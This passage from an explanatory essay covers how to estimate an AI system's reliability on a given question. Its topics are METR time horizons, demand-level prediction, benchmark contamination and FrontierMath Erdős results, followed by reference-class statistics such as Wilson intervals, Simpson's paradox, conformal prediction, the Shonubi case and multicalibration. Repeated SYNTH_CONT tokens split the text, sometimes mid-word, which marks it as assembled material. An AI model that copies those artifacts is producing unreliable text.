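| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% (METR's estimate) |
| 8 hours | 43% |

A user who requires an 85% probability of success could rely on Opus 4.5's unchecked work only for tasks of up to about 15 minutes, although its headline 50% horizon is nearly five hours. The headline figure also doesn't determine how well the model does on short tasks. METR attributed the low 80% horizon of 27 minutes to an unusually flat curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 on its original tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 58 minutes.

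These figures illustrate the method but describe the model only roughly. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because METR had few long tasks. A larger set of tasks later gave an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR then found a mistake in its statistical model, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The curve also depends on the set-up. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differed from METR's, so comparing this estimate with METR's doesn't show how much the reasoning adds.

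A smooth curve can also hide differences between tasks of similar length. Opus 4.5's curve falls from about 63% to 53% between two and four hours, but the model reportedly solved only a quarter of the tasks in that range. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

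In Salmon's terms, the class of tasks about two hours long is not homogeneous. Its success rate of roughly 50% is a fair forecast for a user who knows nothing else about her task, but most of these tasks have success rates far from 50% when run repeatedly. Retrying after a failure would therefore help with some tasks and waste money on others. METR's current procedure uses six runs per task, so "every time" should be read with some caution, because a model that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six.

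In some domains, the time a task takes a human is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed at it. When METR compared domains, it excluded a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. A user would learn little about an AI's reliability on those tasks by sorting them into long and short.

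Difficulty in METR's sense, the time a task takes a person, only partly passes the observability test. Measuring that time requires somebody to finish the task, and by then the user has her answer, so in practice she has to estimate it. METR also estimates the time for most of its longest tasks. In January 2026 it had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. On Opus 4.5's curve, modest errors in her estimate are tolerable. If she expects a task to take 27 minutes and it takes 54, the success rate is 73% instead of 80%.

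She also has to estimate how long the task would take someone new to it, because METR's professionals came to each task without background knowledge, much like newly hired staff. A programmer who has worked on the same software for years might finish in 20 minutes a job that would take a newcomer two hours. If she enters the programmer's 20 minutes, the curve will overstate the model's reliability. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with exact instructions and results that a computer can score, and METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

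### Predicting success on single questions

Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people puts every kind of difficulty on one scale. Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the social sciences, and each runs from 0 to 5 or more. A well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it in her absence. It might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

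GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales by following written rubrics. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of the questions. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions. For each model, they trained a program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program also received a measure of how hard the right answer was to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

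The program was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that in effect uses many reference classes at once. Each tree repeatedly divides past questions by their demand levels until the groups are small. It then gives a new question the success rate of the group it falls into, and the forest averages these rates across all the trees. This avoids having to choose a single right class, but the result still depends on which features someone chose to rate.

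When one question that a model answered correctly was compared with one that it got wrong, the forest gave the correctly answered question the higher probability about 84% of the time, on an average that gave more weight to the more accurate models. A model's overall score can't separate the two questions, because it assigns the same probability to every question. The forest's probabilities differed from the observed rates by about one percentage point on average.

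This accuracy fell when the questions were less like those in the training data. It dropped from 84% to 81% when Zhou and colleagues left whole tasks out of the training, and to 75% when they left out entire benchmarks. The average error in the probabilities rose to about four points. The losses were largest for the models that reason step by step, which were also among the strongest. Zhou and colleagues blame the data, which lacked many combinations of demands and contained few questions hard enough for the best models. More data might help, but users with unusual questions are the most likely to ask something the data doesn't cover.

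Demand levels meet the observability test better than human time does, because a language model can rate a question in moments without anyone having to solve it. The user also needs a random forest trained on the results of the model she is using. The strongest of the 15 models tested was OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since overtaken, so someone would have to run the questions again on a current model. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research written after its publication in *Nature*, presents the method as a way to predict performance on new tasks.

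### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A question can be hard for a model because it is unlike the text the model learned from, even if a person would find it routine. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure was the same. They attributed the difference to language models being trained to predict the next word. A 2024 follow-up found that o1 did much better but still showed the same pattern.

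This kind of novelty fails the observability test. In the cipher experiment, the rate depended on how likely the correct message was, and a user who could judge that would already have decoded it. She can judge whether the question itself looks unusual, but that is a different feature and may be a weaker guide. The atypicality scale that Zhou and colleagues use rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. In their data, more atypical questions also tended to be more difficult in many other ways.

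The opposite problem arises when a model has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that, for some of the problems, every leading model OpenAI had tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Given a short piece of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 named the right function and the exact condition the human programmer had added.

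OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data. Some hidden tests require details that the problem description doesn't mention. One problem can be solved only by adding a parameter with a particular name, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. A high success rate on such problems is a poor guide to how a model will do on a company's private code, which wasn't in its training data.

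The same audit shows how errors in checking can look like difficulty. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Sorting the problems by how often o3 failed would have grouped these flawed ones with the hard ones, and would have underestimated o3's success rate on hard problems with sound tests.

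A user would struggle to repeat OpenAI's check for familiarity on her own question. OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question the tested models over 15 turns and compare their answers with the known fix. A user with an unsolved problem has no known fix to use for comparison. She can be confident that a model hasn't seen her problem if it comes from private records or arose after the model's training ended. But if it resembles material that has been public for years, she usually can't tell whether the model has seen the answer.

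### Solved and unsolved mathematics

The largest gap in Astra's record is in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also runs a test of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had solved by August 2026. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models tested solved none.

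Astra did well on familiar mathematics problems and badly on new ones, but the two tests also differ in difficulty, so novelty may not explain the gap. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose the 68 problems because they were interesting and apparently difficult, and that most had received a great deal of attention from mathematicians over several decades. Problems still open after that much attention are probably hard. Nobody can place them on METR's scale, because nobody knows how long a person would take to solve them.

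The form of the answer also differs, because Epoch's test requires a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean version. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

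A better test of novelty would use new problems of known difficulty. The First Proof project comes close, using problems from its contributors' own research that they had already solved with short proofs but never published. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. This counts against the idea that novelty alone is enough to make current systems fail. The result can't be compared directly with Astra's 3%, because it isn't a rate for any one system and people graded the proofs by reading them.

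Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved the other three in two of four attempts, one of three and one of three. It never solved the remaining 63, though it attempted most of them between two and five times. Like GPT-5's record on two-hour tasks, the 3% is an average over a few problems that Astra can solve reliably, a few that it can solve sometimes and many that it hasn't solved.

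A broader class of Erdős problems would have been even less informative. Bloom's website lists 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved when Epoch announced the test. He notes that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. A model's success rate on "open Erdős problems" could therefore be high or low depending on how many obscure ones the list included.

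Anyone can look up whether a problem is open, so this criterion easily passes the observability test. But the class of open problems changes over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The problems are as difficult as before, but the solutions may be in the training data of a model trained in 2027. Epoch therefore plans to remove any problem solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest.

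The user of the medical assistant can compare dates in the same way before she reads the answer. If regulators approved the new drug after the assistant's training ended, the model's training data can't include any reports about patients who took the drug after its approval, though the assistant's software might look them up. For a drug that has been on sale for 20 years, she can't tell whether the training data included the one published report of a rare interaction.

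## How narrow a class the checked claims can support

An AI system's accuracy can vary with its set-up and with a question's subject, difficulty and date, so a user has reason to sort its record by all of these. But the classes quickly become small. If she distinguishes two set-ups, five subjects and four levels of difficulty, 1,000 checked claims fall into 40 classes with an average of 25 claims each. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Applying it requires a test of whether statistics are reliable, and statistical theory provides part of that test.

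### Bias and chance

Suppose the user wants to know the medical assistant's true rate for rare drug interactions, *q*. She estimates it from *n* checked claims in some class whose true rate is *p*. That class may be the rare interactions themselves or a coarser one. If the checked claims are a random sample of the class, the expected squared error of her estimate is

(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

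The difference *p* − *q* is the bias, which comes from using a class with the wrong rate. The term *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is the variance, which comes from having only *n* claims. Checking more claims reduces the variance but not the bias. Narrowing the class usually reduces the bias but increases the variance. The formula takes the rate for rare interactions as the target, so she can't use it to decide whether to aim at the rate for some finer class.

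She can't compute the variance by substituting the observed rate for *p*. For the new drug, with two right answers out of two, that would give a variance of zero, wrongly implying that two answers are enough to know the rate exactly. The Wilson interval avoids this mistake. At the 95% level, it contains every rate *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*.

| Reference class | Right answers | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
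|---|---|---|---|
| All medical answers | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |
| Pharmacology | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |
| Rare drug interactions | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Rare interactions of the new drug | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34–100% |

The intervals used earlier to illustrate Kyburg's rule came from a more cautious formula, so they were wider for the two small classes (32–77% and 16–100%). The choice of formula changes which class his rule selects. The Wilson intervals start at 34.21% for rare interactions and 34.24% for the new drug, so the new drug's interval no longer contains the other one. Under Kyburg's rule the two intervals then conflict, and the rule selects the new drug because it is the more specific class. Because of this difference of 0.03 percentage points, the user no longer has an interval that lies wholly below 85%.

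To see how bias and variance trade off, suppose the true rates are 80% for pharmacology and 60% for rare interactions. If the user applies the rate from 200 pharmacology answers to a rare interaction, her expected squared error is 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2/200 = 0.0408, or a typical error of about 20 percentage points. Nearly all of it is bias, so 2,000 pharmacology answers would hardly improve the estimate. If she uses *m* checked answers about rare interactions instead, the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4/*m*. This is 0.048 with five answers and 0.040 with six, so the fine class gives a better estimate once she has at least six checked answers.

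She needs only six checked claims because the gap between the two rates is large. If the true rate for rare interactions were 70%, she would need 20 checked claims before the fine class did better, and if it were 75%, she would need 57. A coarse class with a slightly wrong rate can therefore be the better choice until she has many checked claims.

She can also average the two estimates. With six checked claims, their expected errors are almost the same, and averaging them reduces the typical error from 20 points to about 14. Statisticians call this kind of compromise shrinkage, because it pulls the small class's rate towards the large class's rate. The best weights for the average depend on the true gap between the classes, which she has to guess from the same few claims.

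### Better in each class and worse overall

Comparing two sources by their overall rates can be worse than imprecise. Suppose assistants A and B have the following records.

| Source | Easy claims | Hard claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 of 900 (95%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 885 of 1,000 (88.5%) |
| B | 98 of 100 (98%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 548 of 1,000 (54.8%) |

B is better than A on both easy and hard claims, but A has a much higher overall rate because nine tenths of A's claims were easy and nine tenths of B's were hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A user who puts the same questions to both assistants should expect B to do better, whatever her mix of easy and hard questions. If half her questions are hard, A will be right 62.5% of the time and B 74%.

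The overall rates also mislead a user who has only one of the assistants and acts on any answer from a source that is right at least 85% of the time. If she has A, she would act on its answers to hard questions, even though most of those answers are wrong, and if she has B, she would waste time checking its answers to easy questions.

The advice to compare within classes does not hold when an assistant changes how difficult its questions are. Suppose A turns many hard questions into easy ones by asking its users for missing details. Its large share of easy questions is then partly its own achievement, which a comparison at equal difficulty leaves out. The user therefore has to know whether a question's difficulty was settled before the assistant did anything. Dividing the claims once also doesn't guarantee a final ranking, since dividing the easy and hard claims by subject could reverse it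 again.

### Perfect records by chance

Fine classes have a trap of their own. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time on every kind of question, and someone divides 200 of its checked claims into 20 separate classes of ten by a feature that makes no difference, such as the last digits of the question's serial number. Any one class has a perfect record with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. The probability that at least one of the 20 does is

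1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰ ≈ 90%.

A salesman who searches these classes will therefore nearly always find one in which the source has never been wrong. A critic who looks for a class with at most five right answers out of ten will find one about half the time.

The usual interval gives too little protection against this. For ten right answers out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%, but the 95% applies only if the user chose the class before looking at the results. To be 95% confident in all 20 intervals at once, she could compute each at the 99.75% level, which lowers the bottom of the ten-out-of-ten interval to 52%. Or she could search for promising classes in one half of the record and measure their rates in the other half. In that second half, the source will be right about 80% of the time in a class that was perfect by luck, as in all the others.

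The best protection is to fix the list of classes before looking at their rates. The class for the new drug is legitimate if the user picked it because her claim is about that drug, but much less so if she first tried classes based on the patient's age, the hospital and the day of the week, and stopped at this one because she liked its rate.

### What no method can guarantee

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied how far a method for numerical forecasts can work out the right class by itself and guarantee the result for each individual case. Their example is a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. They looked for distribution-free guarantees, which hold whatever pattern the data follow, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

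Split conformal prediction gives such a guarantee on average over all patients. For 95% coverage, where 95% of intervals contain the true outcome, it works as follows.

1. Fit any forecasting model to half of the past cases.
2. Record the size of the model's error on each of the *m* remaining cases.
3. Take the error whose rank from the smallest is 0.95 × (*m* + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, it is the 95th smallest.
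4. Report the model's forecast for the new patient, plus or minus that error.

The new patient's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the limit. That figure is an average over all patients, so the intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if those patients were few and the intervals for older patients were right more than 95% of the time.

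The doctor would prefer 95% coverage for each full description of a patient. But if a method guarantees this for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length for almost every description that has no chance of recurring exactly, according to a theorem that Barber and colleagues credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. The doctor could only say that the patient's blood pressure might change by any amount. No past patient matches the new one exactly, and unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, the data can't rule out that outcomes differ sharply at exactly this description.

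Barber and colleagues then ask for less, namely coverage of at least 1 − *α* in every group that makes up at least a share *δ* of the population. There is a wasteful way to get it. If a method errs for at most a share *αδ* of all patients, its error rate within such a group is at most *α*, even if all its errors occur there. With *α* at 5% and *δ* at 10%, the doctor would give everyone a 99.5% interval. Their main theorem is that when descriptions never repeat, no distribution-free method can do essentially better. The expected length of its intervals is at least the smallest value, for *c* between 0 and 1, of

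(1 − *α*)/(1 − *cα*) × *L*(1 − *cαδ*).

Here *L*(1 − *a*) is the shortest average interval length that someone who knew the whole distribution would need to cover a share 1 − *a* of patients. Setting *c* to 1 gives the wasteful method. Smaller values give a variant that assigns even wider intervals to most patients and empty intervals to the rest, who are chosen at random.

Requiring coverage in every large enough group is so demanding because some groups can consist of just the cases a method gets wrong, as in the collapse of Beebe's rule. For the same reason, as Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, only a perfect predictor of risk is calibrated in every group.

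These theorems concern numerical intervals, but *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the average outcome in an individual case. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, that average is the probability that the answer is right. The results therefore also apply to the medical assistant, unless users keep asking it exactly the same question.

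### Guarantees for a chosen list of classes

A forecaster can avoid this problem by requiring coverage only in classes on a limited list. In one method from Barber and colleagues, the forecaster computes an error limit for each sufficiently large class that contains the new case and uses the widest limit. The coverage guarantee holds for any list, but the intervals are useful only if the list is simple enough.

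Barber and colleagues measure a list's complexity by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases from which the list's classes can pick out every possible subset. For classes of the form "everyone within a certain distance of this patient", the dimension is one more than the number of features, so measuring patients by age and number of drugs gives a dimension of three. But suppose a language model turns each question into at least 2,001 numbers, and the user has 1,000 checked claims. Barber and colleagues prove, for a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, that covering every large enough neighbourhood in such a space is no easier than covering every large enough group.

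Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, improve on this for any finite list of classes, including overlapping ones. Their error limit for a case is the sum of one adjustment for each class that contains it. They choose the adjustments by quantile regression, a way of fitting a limit that a set share of errors should not exceed, and they include the new case in the fit by trying out its possible outcomes. For a list of *g* classes and *n* past cases, coverage within each class *G* is at least 1 − *α*. If the errors vary continuously, it is also at most

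1 − *α* + *g*/((*n* + 1) × P(*G*)),

where P(*G*) is the share of cases that belong to *G*.

Suppose the list has four classes with the same shares as the assistant's, and there are 1,000 past cases. Coverage can then exceed the target by at most 0.4 percentage points over all cases and 2 points in a class as common as pharmacology. The limit rises to 20 points in a class as rare as rare interactions, and to 200 points in one as rare as the new drug, which is effectively no limit. The lower bound holds even in the smallest class, but the method may achieve it there only with intervals too wide to use. Gibbs and colleagues also describe a randomised version whose coverage equals the target exactly.

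Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee covers only the classes on the list. If the list contains pharmacology questions and questions answered with a source, coverage could still be poor for questions that belong to both classes. The user can add the overlap as a third class, but if it contains 15 of 1,000 cases, the limit on the excess there is again about 20 points. The guarantee is also an average over the records she might have had, so her actual record may give somewhat lower coverage. Multicalibration is a similar requirement for stated probabilities.

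### Choosing a class in court

A user can fix her classes before looking, but the parties to a lawsuit each have a reason to propose whichever class helps them. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants to estimate her risk before the spill from women under 50 with no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes or takes hormones. A jury would reject an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but no lawyer will propose one, and intuition gives the jury little help in choosing between two plausible classes.

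Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the statistician's problem of model selection. On his account, a very narrow class is like a curve with too many bends, which follows the random noise in the data and predicts new cases badly, while a very broad class is like a curve with too few, which misses the real pattern. Statisticians have formulas that balance fit against complexity, and a court could use one to compare the classes the parties propose. Cheng thinks a court only needs to know which of the two proposed classes is better, and he doesn't claim that any formula finds the best of all possible classes.

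Akaike's information criterion is the best known of these formulas. It gives a model the score 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of rates the model estimates and *L* is the probability of the record under the best-fitting rates. The model with the lowest score is selected, so each additional rate has to improve the fit, 2 ln *L*, by more than 2. In the assistant's pharmacology record, giving rare interactions a separate rate improves the fit by 7.3, and then giving the new drug its own rate improves it by another 2.6. Both improvements exceed 2, so Akaike's criterion selects the class with two right answers, at 100%. The Bayesian information criterion requires an improvement of ln *n* for each additional rate, which is 5.3 for 200 answers. Only the rate for rare interactions meets that requirement, so this criterion selects 55%. The two formulas lead to opposite verdicts about the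 same claim, so a lawyer could get the preferred verdict by choosing the formula instead of the class.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, the mathematician James Franklin (2010) calls Akaike's criterion a respectable option but doubts that models predict well because they have few parameters. He thinks smoothness matters more, and describes cross-validation, which predicts each case from all the others, as the usual way to choose how much to smooth. But cross-validation doesn't help the user here. Over the 20 answers about rare interactions, the squared errors add up to 5.0 if the new drug has its own class and 5.5 if it doesn't, so cross-validation also favours the class of two.

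Under Franklin's own procedure, she would stop before that point. He selects the features that correlate with the outcome, takes the class of cases that share all of them, and checks whether that class is large enough for a reliable estimate. If it isn't, and the wider classes give different estimates, he regards the problem as unsolved.

Model selection can also go wrong in the same way as a search for perfect records. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* discusses a problem that the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised about using such criteria ad hoc. Someone could look at the data, fix most features of a curve at the values that fit, and count only the remaining one as adjustable, so that the curve scores as simple. Forster and Sober replied that the theory behind Akaike's criterion doesn't permit this use, but a court would still need to know how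 each party arrived at its class.

### The Shonubi case

In December 1991, customs officers at New York's JFK airport stopped Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips, but nobody knew how much he had carried on those. The total mattered because the sentencing guidelines recommended 78 to 97 months in prison for 400 to 700 grams and 151 to 188 months for three to ten kilograms. Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by the eight trips to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months.

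After an appeals court rejected the multiplication, Weinstein collected data on 117 other Nigerian couriers caught at JFK in the same period with swallowed heroin. Their average load was 432.1 grams. Newman (1997) recounts in *United States v. Shonubi* that the government's expert drew seven of these loads at random 100,000 times and estimated a 75% chance that the seven earlier trips totalled more than 2,712.6 grams. Experts appointed by Weinstein assumed that couriers start with small loads and work up, and estimated 1,479 or 1,930 grams for all eight trips. Weinstein settled on one to three kilograms, added an increase for obstructing justice, and again arrived at a sentence of 151 months.

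The appeals court threw out that sentence too and ordered a new one based on 427.4 grams. Newman, who wrote its opinion, held that the loads of 117 other people were not "specific evidence" of what Shonubi had carried. His reasons were partly legal. The court demanded better evidence of uncharged conduct because the guidelines punished it as severely as a proven crime. So the ruling doesn't show that the 117 couriers were a bad class for estimating a load. Their average was almost the same as Shonubi's one measured load, and the experts' estimates differed mainly because they disagreed about whether he had started with small loads.

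The statistician Michael Finkelstein, who testified for the defence, raised a sampling problem that affects any record. A chemist had weighed four of the 103 balloons, and because those four were chosen at random, the result could be extended to the rest. The 117 couriers were in the data because they had been caught, and couriers with heavier loads may be easier to catch. Adding more caught couriers would not remove that bias.

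Checked claims can be unrepresentative in the same way. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and users check 10% of its right answers but 30% of its wrong ones, because wrong answers more often look odd. The checked answers will be right 75% of the time, and the interval estimated from them will narrow around 75% as the record grows. The formula for squared error omits this bias because it assumes a random sample.

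### When a narrower class changes the decision

These difficulties matter less to a user who only needs to decide whether to check an answer before acting on it. With the earlier losses of 15 units for checking and 100 for acting on a wrong answer, her threshold is an 85% rate of correct answers. Dividing a class helps her only if it moves the rate for some of its members across that threshold.

If the observed rates are true, dividing medical answers into pharmacology and the rest passes this test. If she treats all answers alike, she acts on every one and loses 10 units on average. If she checks the pharmacology answers and acts on the others, which are right 92.5% of the time, her average loss is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 9. Dividing pharmacology further into rare interactions, at 55%, and the rest, at 83%, does not reduce her loss because she should check both. Six checked claims about rare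 interactions would give her a better estimate than 200 about pharmacology, but she should check the answer at either of the assumed true rates, 80% or 60%.

Sentencing bands work the same way. The court-appointed experts' two totals for Shonubi differed by about 450 grams, but both fell between one and three kilograms and led to the same recommended sentence. The choice between their assumptions and the government expert's mattered more, because adding his figure of 2,712.6 grams for the earlier trips to the 427.4 grams from the last one brings the total above three kilograms.

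The test can't settle a conflict between two classes on opposite sides of the threshold. Stern imagines six patients, three of whom will have a heart attack or some other event. There are nine ways to divide them into a high-risk group of three with two events and a low-risk group of three with one. All nine are equally accurate, yet every patient is in the high-risk group in some divisions and the low-risk group in others. If treatment depends on the group, a doctor has to choose a division for a reason other than accuracy.

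In less extreme cases, the test shows where further checking would help. The whole interval for rare interactions is below 85%, so more checked answers are unlikely to change what the user does. For the other 180 pharmacology answers, the interval runs from 77% to 88%, and a larger sample might show that she can act on them. She wouldn't lose much by choosing wrongly here, since at a true rate of 87%, checking would leave her only two units per answer worse off than acting. For the new drug, the interval runs from 34% to 100%, so she should check the answer, which will also add a third checked claim to that class. Even if every answer about the drug is right, the class will need 22 checked answers before its whole interval is above 85%.

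## Making one forecast hold in many classes at once

The methods so far start with a class and apply its rate to the new claim. A forecaster can instead give every claim its own probability and then compare those probabilities with the observed rates in many classes. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, take this distinction from the statistician Philip Dawid, who calls the first approach "group to individual" and the second "individual to group". On the second approach, the user of the medical assistant needs probabilities that are right on average both for pharmacology, where the rate is 80%, and for answers that cite a source, where it is 95%, so she doesn't have to choose between the two rates.

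### Calibration and multicalibration

A forecast is calibrated if, among the claims that get a certain probability, that share is right. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the forecast gives to claim *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then for every value *v*,

P(*y* = 1 | *f*(*x*) = *v*) = *v*.

Calibration over all answers together is a weak requirement. If 90% of the assistant's answers are right, someone who gave every answer a probability of 90% would be calibrated, but would be far too confident in the answers about rare drug interactions.

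Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the same agreement within every class on a fixed list. For every class *S* on the list and every value *v*,

P(*y* = 1 | *f*(*x*) = *v* and *x* is in *S*) = *v*.

The classes may overlap. In practice, forecasters accept small differences and ignore any combination of class and probability that contains very few claims. The constant forecast of 90% fails if the list includes pharmacology.

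Multicalibration's requirement resembles Salmon's idea of a homogeneous class, within which no admissible feature changes the rate. Roth and Tolbert note that nobody can verify Salmon's condition with finite data, because it covers every possible way of dividing the class. Multicalibration covers only the listed classes, so it avoids the obstacle that rules out useful guarantees for each individual patient.

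### Correcting a forecast class by class

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to turn any forecast into a multicalibrated one.

1. Find a listed class and a probability at which the forecast differs from the observed rate by more than the tolerance.
2. Shift the forecast for those claims by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such class and probability remain.

In the assistant's record of 1,000 answers, 200 are about pharmacology, 400 cite a source and 15 do both. Suppose someone has now checked those 15 and found 14 right. The user puts pharmacology and citing a source on her list and starts with a forecast of 90% for every answer. She tolerates differences of up to two percentage points and ignores any combination with fewer than 50 checked answers.

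If she begins with pharmacology, she finds that only 80% of the 200 answers were right and lowers their forecast to 80%. She then turns to the answers that cite a source. Fifteen of them now have a forecast of 80%, too few to test. The other 385 still have a forecast of 90%, but 366 of them (95%) were right, so she raises their forecast to 95% and is finished.

If she starts with the answers that cite a source, she raises all 400 to 95%. Of the 185 pharmacology answers still at 90%, 146 (79%) were right, so she lowers all 185 to 79%. The 15 answers in both classes are again too few to test, so this time they stay at 95%.

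| Answers | Right | Forecast if pharmacology comes first | Forecast if sources come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology, no source | 146 of 185 (79%) | 80% | 79% |
| Pharmacology, with a source | 14 of 15 (93%) | 80% | 95% |
| Other subjects, with a source | 366 of 385 (95%) | 95% | 95% |
| Other subjects, no source | 374 of 415 (90%) | 90% | 90% |

Both forecasts pass every test she can run, and they differ by at most one percentage point on 985 of the 1,000 answers. But for a new pharmacology answer that cites a source, one gives 80% and the other 95%. With her threshold of 85%, she should check the answer under the first forecast and trust it under the second. The original conflict between the two overlapping classes therefore remains where she has too few recorded answers to settle it. Adding the overlap to her list would help little, since the 95% interval for 14 right answers out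 of 15 runs from 70% to 99%.

The corrections always end because each one makes the forecast more accurate. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² over all claims, for which lower is better. Let *d* be the observed rate in some group of claims minus the average forecast there. Adding *d* to each forecast in the group changes the group's average squared error by *d*² − 2*d* × *d* = −*d*², so the overall score falls by *d*² times the group's share of all claims. For example, lowering the pharmacology forecasts by ten points reduces the score by 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002, from 0.090 to 0.088. With the user's limits, every correction reduces the score by at least 0.05 × 0.02² = 0.00002. She needed two corrections and could never have needed more than 4,500, since the score started at 0.090 and can't fall below zero.

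According to Roth and Tolbert, the number of checked claims needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so a long list of classes requires little extra data. The number rises much faster as the rarest class becomes rarer. A hospital could therefore add hundreds of common classes with fewer extra checked claims than it would need to add one class as rare as the new drug's interactions.

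### When two models disagree

The user produced both of her forecasts from one record, but doctors often have to choose between models that different teams built from different data. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three scores for the risk of heart disease. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Computer scientists call this kind of disagreement between models predictive multiplicity.

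Roth and colleagues prove that such a conflict can't last over a large share of cases if both sides accept the same data and are willing to correct their models. Suppose a hospital has two models, A and B, that estimate how likely each of the assistant's answers is to be right. Their estimates differ by more than ten percentage points for 20% of the answers. The hospital can proceed as follows.

1. It separates the disputed answers for which A's estimate is higher from those for which B's is higher. One of these groups must contain at least half of the disputed answers, or 10% of all answers. Suppose A is higher in the larger group, which contains 12% of all answers.
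2. It averages each model's estimates over that group. Since A's estimate is more than ten points higher for every answer, the averages also differ by more than ten. Suppose they are 90% and 70%.
3. It measures how many answers in the group were right. No rate can be within five points of both averages, so at least one model must be wrong. If the rate is 74%, A is off by 16 points and B by four.
4. It lowers A's estimates for the whole group by 16 points, compares the models again and repeats the procedure.

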